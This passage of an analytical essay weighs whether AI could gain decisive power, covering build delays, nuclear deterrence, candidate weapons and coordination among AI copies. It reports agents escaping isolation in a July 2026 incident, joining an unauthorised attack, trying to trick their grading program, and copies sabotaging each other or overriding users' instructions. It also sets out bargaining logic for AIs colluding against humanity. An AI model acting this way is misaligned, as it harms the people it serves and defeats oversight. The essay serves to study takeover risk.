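MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for power stations and high-tech factories at one to three years, not counting permits. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took only ten months. Chip factories tend to take longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Even in a finished plant, an advanced chip takes roughly three months to make.

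Data centres can go up much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got its Colossus computer in Memphis running in 122 days. It moved into an empty factory, brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection, and used chips that Nvidia was already mass-producing. Much of the time saved therefore came from using things that others had already built.

### Evidence from laboratories

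A person with expert advice may still lack the practical skill to follow it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models without the usual safety classifiers. The participants received safety training and a lesson in using AI, but otherwise had to work out for themselves what to do.

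Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped.

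The participants' records suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the molecular cloning task. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but were about as likely as the others to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

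The trial is weak evidence about current systems, because it tested models from mid-2025, and so few people finished that it could have missed a sizeable benefit. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. An AI with money could also hire experienced technicians instead of teaching beginners. But the trial shows that models with high scores on biology tests didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

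Robots can supply some of the missing skill. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, the experiments cut the cost of making the protein to 40 per cent below the previous best. The robots could test thousands of mixtures in a round, but GPT-5 could not use the results to design the next round until the tests were finished. The result covers only one protein, and people still had to prepare materials for the robots.

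### Ways round the delays

Simulation can replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that matching one year of its output by experiment would have taken 80 years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined in laboratories over several decades. Where no such data exist, someone has to collect them first or know the underlying physics well enough to calculate the answer.

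Running experiments in parallel helps most when they don't depend on one another. Suppose an engineer is searching a million designs for the one that works, and each test shows whether it is in a given group. Running ten tests at a time, each covering a tenth of the remaining designs, would find it in six rounds. Running 1,000 at a time, each covering a thousandth, would find it in two. A hundred times as much equipment would therefore make the search only three times as fast. If each round took a month, the engineer would still wait two months.

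MacAskill and Moorhouse think a huge increase in research effort would overcome such limits. By their estimate, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort, and AI could supply at least ten million times as much over the decade after it matches human researchers. They say AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of research on choosing the most informative experiments. But they concede in a footnote that the case "no longer seems clear" if extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that can't run side by side. In that scenario, ten million times the effort would make progress only about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

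Better designs can also reduce the number of trials. NASA originally planned to test the Saturn V moon rocket one stage at a time, but in 1963 it decided to fly all three stages together from the first flight. The rocket carried astronauts round the Moon on its third flight, in December 1968. Flying a crew so soon was risky, since two engines had shut down early on the second flight, and it depended on years of testing engines and stages on the ground. A superhuman engineer might skip more of those tests, but it would take a larger risk whenever a design involved materials or conditions that nobody had measured.

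An AI could avoid building things itself by using existing factories and hired people. Contract manufacturers already make parts to order from digital files, and an AI could order from hundreds of them at once. This is probably the quickest way to turn an ordinary design into a product. It works less well for a new kind of product, which may need tools or materials that no supplier has. Every order also gives a person a chance to ask what the part is for.

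### Which delays shrink with intelligence

Greater intelligence would shorten design, fault-finding and the choice of experiments the most, because these consist almost entirely of thinking. It would also shorten delays caused by poor organisation, such as a building crew waiting for steel that someone forgot to order. Projects would need fewer rounds of testing wherever simulations or existing data could predict the results.

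The length of each round would shrink much less. Cells need time to divide, concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength, and a container ship needs around two weeks to cross the Pacific. Doctors can't observe a drug's ten-year effects in one year. The AI can sometimes avoid a wait, for example by using air freight or a faster-growing organism, but it can't speed up the original process. It would also have to wait for official permission, unless it can persuade officials to hurry or is willing to act without their approval.

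How much these delays would protect people therefore depends on what an AI needs to build. A new robot industry would take years to build, but a cyberattack uses existing computers and networks, so it can succeed within a day, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did in AISI's tests. An AI that could get what it needed by seizing existing machines would avoid most of these delays.

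## Technologies that might be decisive, and nuclear retaliation

A new robot industry would take years to build, so people who expect a rapid takeover often imagine that a superintelligence would invent a single decisive weapon. The hardest obstacle for any such weapon is nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several could destroy an attacker's cities even after losing most of their own forces. An attacker would have to find and destroy those weapons, stop their owners from firing them, survive whatever got through, or win without giving anyone a target to retaliate against.

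A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the security analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy explained how states protect this capability. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines.

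The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons can protect a weak state, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a government fighting for its survival can outbid a much richer opponent. Even enormous economic growth from AI would therefore not allow a state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

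Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 100 hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. On average one weapon would survive, and one is enough to destroy a city. The table gives the chance of complete success for other numbers.

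| Chance of destroying each weapon | 10 weapons | 100 weapons | 1,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The outcomes may not be independent. If all 100 weapons shared a flaw that let the attacker disable them together, the chance of complete success could be close to 99 per cent. States guard against this by keeping several kinds of weapon with different weaknesses. A mistake that affects every strike, such as misunderstanding how the defender hides its launchers, could also ruin the attack.

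Missile defence would improve the attacker's chances. If it stopped 90 per cent of surviving weapons, each of the 100 would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through, and the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. Submarines are a bigger problem because one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If the attacker missed a single submarine, about 20 of those warheads could get through the same defence.

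Fearon doubts that an attacker could estimate these probabilities, since the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it against the real enemy. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. This uncertainty should deter a leader who would be risking their country. It might not deter an AI that expected people to shut it down anyway, because it could prefer a 37 per cent chance to no chance.

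### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is full of background noise, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British submarine and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

The technologies that might find submarines already exist in early forms. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the faint wake of a moving submarine, magnetic sensors can pick up a steel hull at short range, and underwater drones could follow a submarine once something else had found it. AI could combine these readings and filter out noise. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of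 progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. The paper presents this as an illustration because the uncertainties are too large for a quantitative forecast. Faster progress in sensing would still be a real problem for navies, which keep submarines for decades and can't redesign the hulls whenever sensors improve.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A navy can make its submarines harder to track by building quieter ones, using decoys, or patrolling close to home, where it can keep an enemy's sensors out. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the great powers could put missile submarines in lakes such as Superior or Baikal.

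Mobile launchers are probably easier to find than submarines, because radar satellites can image land through cloud and darkness. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that satellites searching for submarines could also track launchers. But launchers can hide in tunnels and under bridges or netting. During the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for six weeks, and a later air force survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single one. Both sensors and decoys have improved greatly since then.

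AI may help the side that is hiding as much as the side that is searching. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives the example of underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine, and predicts that any lead in this contest will be short-lived and hard to assess. That seems right for rivals with similar AI, but a state several years ahead might have both better sensors and a better understanding of its rival's decoys.

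### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker could also try to stop the order to fire from reaching the weapons. This is a more immediate worry than a transparent ocean because AI has advanced so quickly at hacking. Fearon recommends stricter air-gapping, or keeping critical computers physically separate from outside networks. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says that an AI would have no reliable way round an air gap. Air gaps can still be crossed. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges whose control computers were not connected to the internet. But an attacker must depend on people or equipment to carry the software across, which is slower and riskier than attacking over a network.

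Disabling a command system would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone repaired the system. Some states have prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British missile submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for this situation. Russia reportedly keeps Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership.

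Fearon considers a near-perfect missile defence even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. America's main defence against long-range missiles has hit its target in just over half of its tests. Opponents can overwhelm a defence with extra missiles and decoys, or evade it with missiles that change course unpredictably. They could also use weapons other than missiles, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

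Pimpale makes the best case that AI could overcome these obstacles, and it relies on lower costs rather than new physics. Missile defence has favoured the attacker because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, while costs in countries with weaker AI stayed the same. The leading state could then afford dense networks of satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate weapons would also need less explosive power, which he thinks could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one.

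Pimpale's figures don't fully support a tenfold reduction. At the two space companies he examines, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, mostly manufacturing and materials, by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. He expects some of these savings, because manufacturing also employs engineers and many components are expensive mainly because of testing and design. But in his example, where a missile costs $1 million, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, though that might still be enough for a much richer state.

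Rivals would also see thousands of satellites going up. They could build more weapons, sabotage the leader's AI projects or attack before the new system was ready. The leader could therefore carry out this kind of disarming strike only if it held its advantage for several years and rivals failed to disrupt it.

### Drone forces

Drone forces are the candidate closest to existing technology. AI could coordinate very large numbers of drones faster than any human staff, and an army without similar systems might lose badly. Weisiger gives two reasons to expect a smaller advantage against a capable opponent. First, armies learn to vary their plans at random, so even a perfect strategist would lose a significant share of the time. Second, attackers take heavy losses breaking through well-prepared defences that are spread out and under cover, even by the best possible route.

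Randomising stops an opponent from predicting a plan, but it doesn't make a weak side strong, as the AI Ataraxos showed by beating the human champion at Stratego. Weisiger's point about defences is better. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and netting. A drone force would lose drones so quickly that it would depend on factories to replace them.

Drones can also damage part of a nuclear force. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to hit strategic bombers on their airfields. The attack did little to weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, because its submarines and missiles were unharmed.

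### Pathogens and attackers without cities

An attacker who used an engineered pathogen could escape nuclear retaliation, because the victims might not know whom to punish. The natural influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed perhaps 50 million people. Fearon quotes a 2025 review which found that experts remain divided on whether anyone could design a much worse pathogen. Early detection, clean indoor air, isolation and vaccines could limit the harm. States have had a reason not to use contagious weapons, since their own people would fall ill. An AI would not have this reason, but it would need some way to replace the workers who maintained its machines.

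In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND studied whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that this would be immensely difficult but could not rule it out. But causing extinction is much harder than defeating humanity. A pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 survivors, who could hardly stop an AI from doing what it liked. The study is therefore stronger evidence against extinction than against a decisive advantage.

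Nuclear deterrence also assumes that the attacker has something to lose. Pimpale notes that threats to cities can't deter a terrorist or dictator who cares about neither his own life nor his country's people. A rogue AI has no cities to threaten. States could bomb the data centres it used, but these might be on their own territory, and copies of the AI might be running elsewhere. Fearon's argument is about states, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. His argument gives good reason to doubt that one country could use AI to conquer another, but much less reason to doubt that an AI could overpower all countries. Such an AI would still have to protect its power supply and chip factories from nuclear-armed governments, and it might find it easier to gain influence inside those governments than to fight them.

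### Molecular nanotechnology

The most ambitious candidate is the "assembler", which the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Assemblers would be machines the size of large molecules that build objects by controlling exactly where chemical reactions occur. An assembler that could copy itself would produce about a trillion descendants after 40 doublings, so a single one could lead to mass production of almost anything, including weapons. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed rigid, diamond-like machine parts designed to work in a vacuum.

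The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so there would be no room for enough of them to control every atom in a reaction. Some atoms would also bond to a finger and would not come off. Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and living cells already use molecular machines to build proteins.

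When the two men debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler was right that Smalley had attacked a design Drexler hadn't proposed. But cells are evidence only that molecular machines can make the sorts of things found in living organisms, which is much less than Drexler had promised. In a 2006 review, America's National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such manufacturing systems would perform, and called for experiments.

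Experimental progress has been slow. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to remove and replace a single silicon atom by mechanical force, but nobody has since built anything like an assembler. The physicist Richard Jones argued in 2008 that heat would constantly shake rigid nanoscale parts and that their surfaces would tend to stick together or rearrange themselves. Cells use soft, flexible machines that exploit these same effects. If Jones is right, advanced nanotechnology would look more like biology than like a miniature factory.

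Yudkowsky has long used nanotechnology to illustrate how a superintelligence could win quickly. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, an AI gets unwitting people to make proteins that form primitive nanomachines. These build better machines, which spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might think of something better. If the plan worked, nobody would be left to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

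A physicist who writes as titotal examined this scenario on the EA Forum in 2023. He found only a small research effort on diamond-like nanomachines and no demonstration that anyone could build them as the scenario requires. His findings are strong evidence that people are far from this technology, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because so few researchers may have missed a great deal. Still, the AI would need several generations of new machines to work after hardly any testing, and each failed generation would use up laboratory time. So even if self-replicating nanomachines are possible, they may not be a quick way to gain power.

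### Inventions nobody has foreseen

No known technology seems able to free an attacker from nuclear retaliation quickly, but that doesn't show that no possible technology could. Fearon compares some arguments about superintelligence to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If a writer can give AI any power that physics allows, no countermeasure will be enough. He suggests asking what a superintelligence could not do, such as predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private.

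Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Before modern medicine, people would have struggled to imagine a virus, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses unknown inventions, but it doesn't show that such an invention is likely. Fearon mainly objects that governments can't plan around unlimited powers, which may be true even if one of those powers is real.

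Pimpale expects the first decisive technology to be one that people have already thought of, because foreseen technologies are usually easier to reach and an attacker who feared being overtaken would use the first one that worked. He points out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. But Wells could draw on the recent discovery of radioactivity, which a novelist writing in 1814 could not have done. Pruet and colleagues list important inventions that came as a surprise, including the gene-editing tool CRISPR and generative AI.

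History allows a very rough estimate. As far as anyone knows, no invention has let one nuclear power safely disarm another in the 65 years or so since missile submarines entered service. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has not happened yet. After n years without it, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

With n = 65, this gives 1.5 per cent for the next year. If AI compressed a century of military research into a decade, m would be 100 and the chance over that decade would be 60 per cent. These numbers are too crude for a forecast, because the rule starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally likely, and the calculation ignores new ways of hiding weapons. But they show that a long record of stability is much less reassuring if research becomes ten times faster.

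Countermeasures protect a state better against gradual improvements than against a breakthrough that a rival uses within weeks, because new submarines take years to build and large numbers of decoys take at least months to deploy. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusion about deterrence. But an attacker moving that quickly would have to trust a weapon that nobody had used against a real opponent.

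## Many copies acting together

People who ask whether AI could overpower humanity often don't specify whether they mean one agent, many copies of one model, or a collection of models from different makers. Each would need something different to act as one side.

| Who is acting | What would make it one side | What could split it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A single memory and a single set of instructions | Very little, but it can do only one agent's work |
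| Copies of one model | Trained goals that favour the same outcome, whichever copy brings it about | Different instructions or memories, or goals about the copy itself |
| Models from different makers | A bargain or a common enemy | Rivalry, distrust, or a better offer from people |

### What copies gain

A new copy of an AI model starts with all the model's skills, whereas a hospital that needs ten more surgeons has to find ten people who have each trained for over a decade. In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people underestimate human-level AI because they think about how clever one model will be. He says AIs' collective advantages come from being digital, since they can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025). (Distilling means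 training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.) Patel imagines a chief executive whose copies oversee every department and pass what they learn back to the original.

Copying also helps with trust. An employer could test one copy thoroughly and then duplicate it, instead of vetting thousands of strangers. Banks pay for auditors because a trader may want something different from what the bank wants. Barings, for example, collapsed in 1995 after a trader hid his losses. If every copy wants the same outcome, none gains by cheating the others, and much of the cost of monitoring disappears.

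*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) took this argument further by considering emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Hardware is limited, so a group of copies gets more done if each accepts deletion whenever another could make better use of its hardware. Such groups would tend to outcompete groups whose members insisted on surviving. Shulman expected this competition to produce superorganisms, groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. He thought superorganisms could raise the chance that human values are overridden, but could also help solve global coordination problems. His talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

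The argument depends on what determines which groups multiply. At present AI companies decide this, and they mostly copy the models that customers will pay for. Customers have no obvious reason to want a model that sacrifices itself for its copies, though companies do want models that accept being switched off.

Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, treated Shulman's paper as an extra argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world, which he rejects. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he starts from the same technology, brain emulation, but predicts a competitive economy. He expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. Copies of one person would form a clan and trust one another more than outsiders, but firms would still need members of several clans, because no clan would be best at everything.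 Copies of a language model would depend less on outsiders than these clans do, since one model can write software, contracts and chemistry reports.

### How many copies could run at once

The hardware that trains a model can also run it. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word). Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. A data centre that trains a model on D tokens in T seconds could therefore generate about 3D/T tokens a second, whatever the model's size, if it used its chips as efficiently as in training. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text. At a third of the efficiency, the data centre would generate about D/T tokens a second.

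Suppose that training covers 50 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and that each copy writes 50 tokens a second. The number of copies is then

(5 × 10^13) / (8.64 × 10^6 × 50) ≈ 116,000

Working around the clock, the copies would work as many hours as nearly 500,000 people with 40-hour weeks, before counting their greater speed. Developers rarely publish these inputs for their best models, so the real number could easily be ten times higher or lower. This estimate is far below Karnofsky's 300 million because he assumed a much larger training run in the 2030s. For comparison, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments in July 2026.

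### Identical mistakes

If nine advisers were each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote would be wrong only about once in 1,100 votes, but if they were copies that always made the same mistakes, the majority would still be wrong one time in ten.

Real copies do not always make identical choices, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that their choices are surprisingly similar. When 30 agents started work on a computer game together, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that shared a computer system each repeatedly asked it to run their own jobs. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

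Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does worse if all betray than if none do. Players who know they will all choose alike have a good reason to cooperate. The agents could talk to one another and all settled on the same strategy, but they then betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. Anthropic gives few details of this experiment, so it is weak evidence about copies in general, but it suggests that thinking alike is not enough to make copies cooperate.

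Similarity also helps an opponent, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool many others.

### Copies with different aims

Copies begin to differ as soon as they receive different instructions and build up different memories. Anthropic tested this by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging one another's work and locking one another out.

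Anthropic ran 120 of these contests for each model. Most of those between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98 per cent of those between copies of the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a performance contest, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. That is better than sabotage, but it means that copies can agree among themselves to override those instructions.

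A goal can also divide copies with identical training. If a model's goal is its own survival, each copy has a different goal, like two people competing for the last seat in a lifeboat. Copies share a goal only if it concerns something outside themselves, such as a company's profits. Shulman's superorganisms would need such goals.

### When more agents help

As in human organisations, the number of possible links between agents grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so 116,000 copies would have about 6.7 billion. Agents can avoid most of these links by reporting to a coordinator, but the coordinator then has to understand all their reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product with a coordinator, in which a lead agent plans the research and creates other agents to search in parallel.

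*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) varied the number of agents building web applications from 1 to 32. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, while total token use kept rising. These results measure token use in one model and don't show which team wrote the best software.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the performance of single agents and small teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows how the best team structure performed on each kind of task, relative to a single agent.

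| Task | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% |
| Web research | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | −2.1% |
| Planning in a crafting game | −39.1% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into parts, such as news, company filings and operations. In the crafting game, each step depends on the one before, so extra agents mostly repeated work or sent messages. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work.

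The change averaged −0.3 per cent across all tasks and types of team. Each team had to share the computing budget of a single agent, so this result doesn't show that extra copies are useless. An AI that obtained more hardware could add copies without reducing the computing power available to each one. The experiment was also limited to models from 2025 and teams of at most four agents.

Larger groups of newer models have had mixed results. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens and could choose where to search. In the areas that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

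Copies can also fail to share what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts that favoured the better option were divided among the agents. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent.

### The July 2026 incident

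The largest known case of AI agents organising themselves began during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. METR, working with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 of them joined the unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the main model involved was an unreleased internal one and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, so the participants were mostly copies of one model.

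The agents formed an organisation without being told to. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents were posting. Some became coordinators, and one of these sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. The agents made rules about who could change shared equipment and who could veto a plan, and later used digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that were active when the attack began soon joined it. METR describes an agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

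The organisation often worked badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent. Inventions also didn't spread automatically between copies. No agent used the first personal mailbox, and about five hours later another agent apparently invented the idea independently. The first clear case of copying that METR found came roughly eight hours after that.

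Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they wanted to trick the program they believed would grade them. One general trick would have helped them all, so they could cooperate even if each cared only about its own grade. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the grading program and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

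Some agents did take risks for the others by running experiments that could ruin their own attempts, and METR noticed no agents that shared the benefits while leaving the work to others. But several of the agents that volunteered believed they had already lost their chance of a good grade, so they had little to lose. Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted collective" therefore fits some of the agents much better than others.

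During the period METR studied, the agents never found the general trick they wanted. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Nobody knows whether they would have kept cooperating after solving their common problem, or if their interests had begun to conflict. METR's investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The incident is strong evidence that copies can organise without permission, but weak evidence that they share a lasting purpose.

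### Whether different systems would collude

Models from different makers have less in common, so people might be able to use them to check one another. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people can readily prevent superintelligent question-answering systems from colluding. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats his argument and examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish system.

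Collusion becomes harder as the systems grow more numerous and more different in their knowledge and roles. For example, one system could design a power station while others earned rewards for finding dangerous flaws in the design, without knowing who else was checking it. If each of 20 systems had a 95 per cent chance of keeping a conspiracy secret, and their choices were independent, the chance that all of them kept it would be

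0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Critics reply that very capable systems would look for a bargain that left them all better off. Suppose two AIs share no goals, and each values controlling the world at 1 and being switched off at 0. If they displaced humanity together and then tossed a coin for control, the expected value for each would be 0.5, so both would prefer this to being switched off.

People could try to outbid such a bargain by offering one AI something worth 0.6 to expose the other. That AI would have to trust people to keep their promise after the danger had passed, though it would also have to trust the other AI, which might seize control instead of tossing the coin. AIs that could verify each other's intentions would have an advantage over people here, but there is no reliable way yet to read a model's intentions from its internal workings.

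Anthropic's pricing experiment shows that selfish agents can collude easily under the right conditions. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they didn't, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. But the agents all appear to have been versions of Claude, and sellers in a repeated market can see a price cut and respond in the next round. Conspirators planning a single attempt to seize power might not discover a betrayal until it was too late, so they would find it harder to trust one another.

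Drexler's approach also needs systems that differ from one another in practice. Models from rival companies learn from much of the same text and may share blind spots, so their choices would not be fully independent. If one system is far more capable than the rest, the weaker ones may fail to recognise a dangerous plan even when they have good reason to report it.

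## How large a lead would have to be

AI systems can keep one another in check only while they are roughly equal, so it matters how far ahead one of them could get. Bostrom argued that this depends on the gap between the leading project and the next, and on how long the takeoff lasts. If the second project is six months behind and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will have a superintelligence before any other project's takeoff has begun. With the same gap and a ten-year takeoff, the two projects will go through nearly all of it together. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) puts the gap in some past technology races at a few months to a few years.

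The second project may be too late even if its takeoff begins before the leader's ends. If progress speeds up, the leader makes its largest gains at the end of its takeoff, when a project slightly behind may still be far inferior. Shulman and Armstrong applied this point to military power in 2011, arguing that rivals only a few months behind might be many technological generations behind. They thought a lead of many generations was much more likely than a lead of one to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The leader would therefore not need a single miraculous weapon, although it would still have to build whatever its AI designed.

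The first five nuclear powers carried out their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up with the United States despite extensive spying, and Britain took seven despite having worked on the Manhattan Project. If AI had sped up progress tenfold during those years, the four-year American monopoly would have covered 40 years of development at the normal pace.

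### The Gulf War

The usual evidence that a technological lead can decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantages included guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night, all of which the Iraqis could understand.

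Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a project could gain a lead of 20 to 30 years in two or three years.

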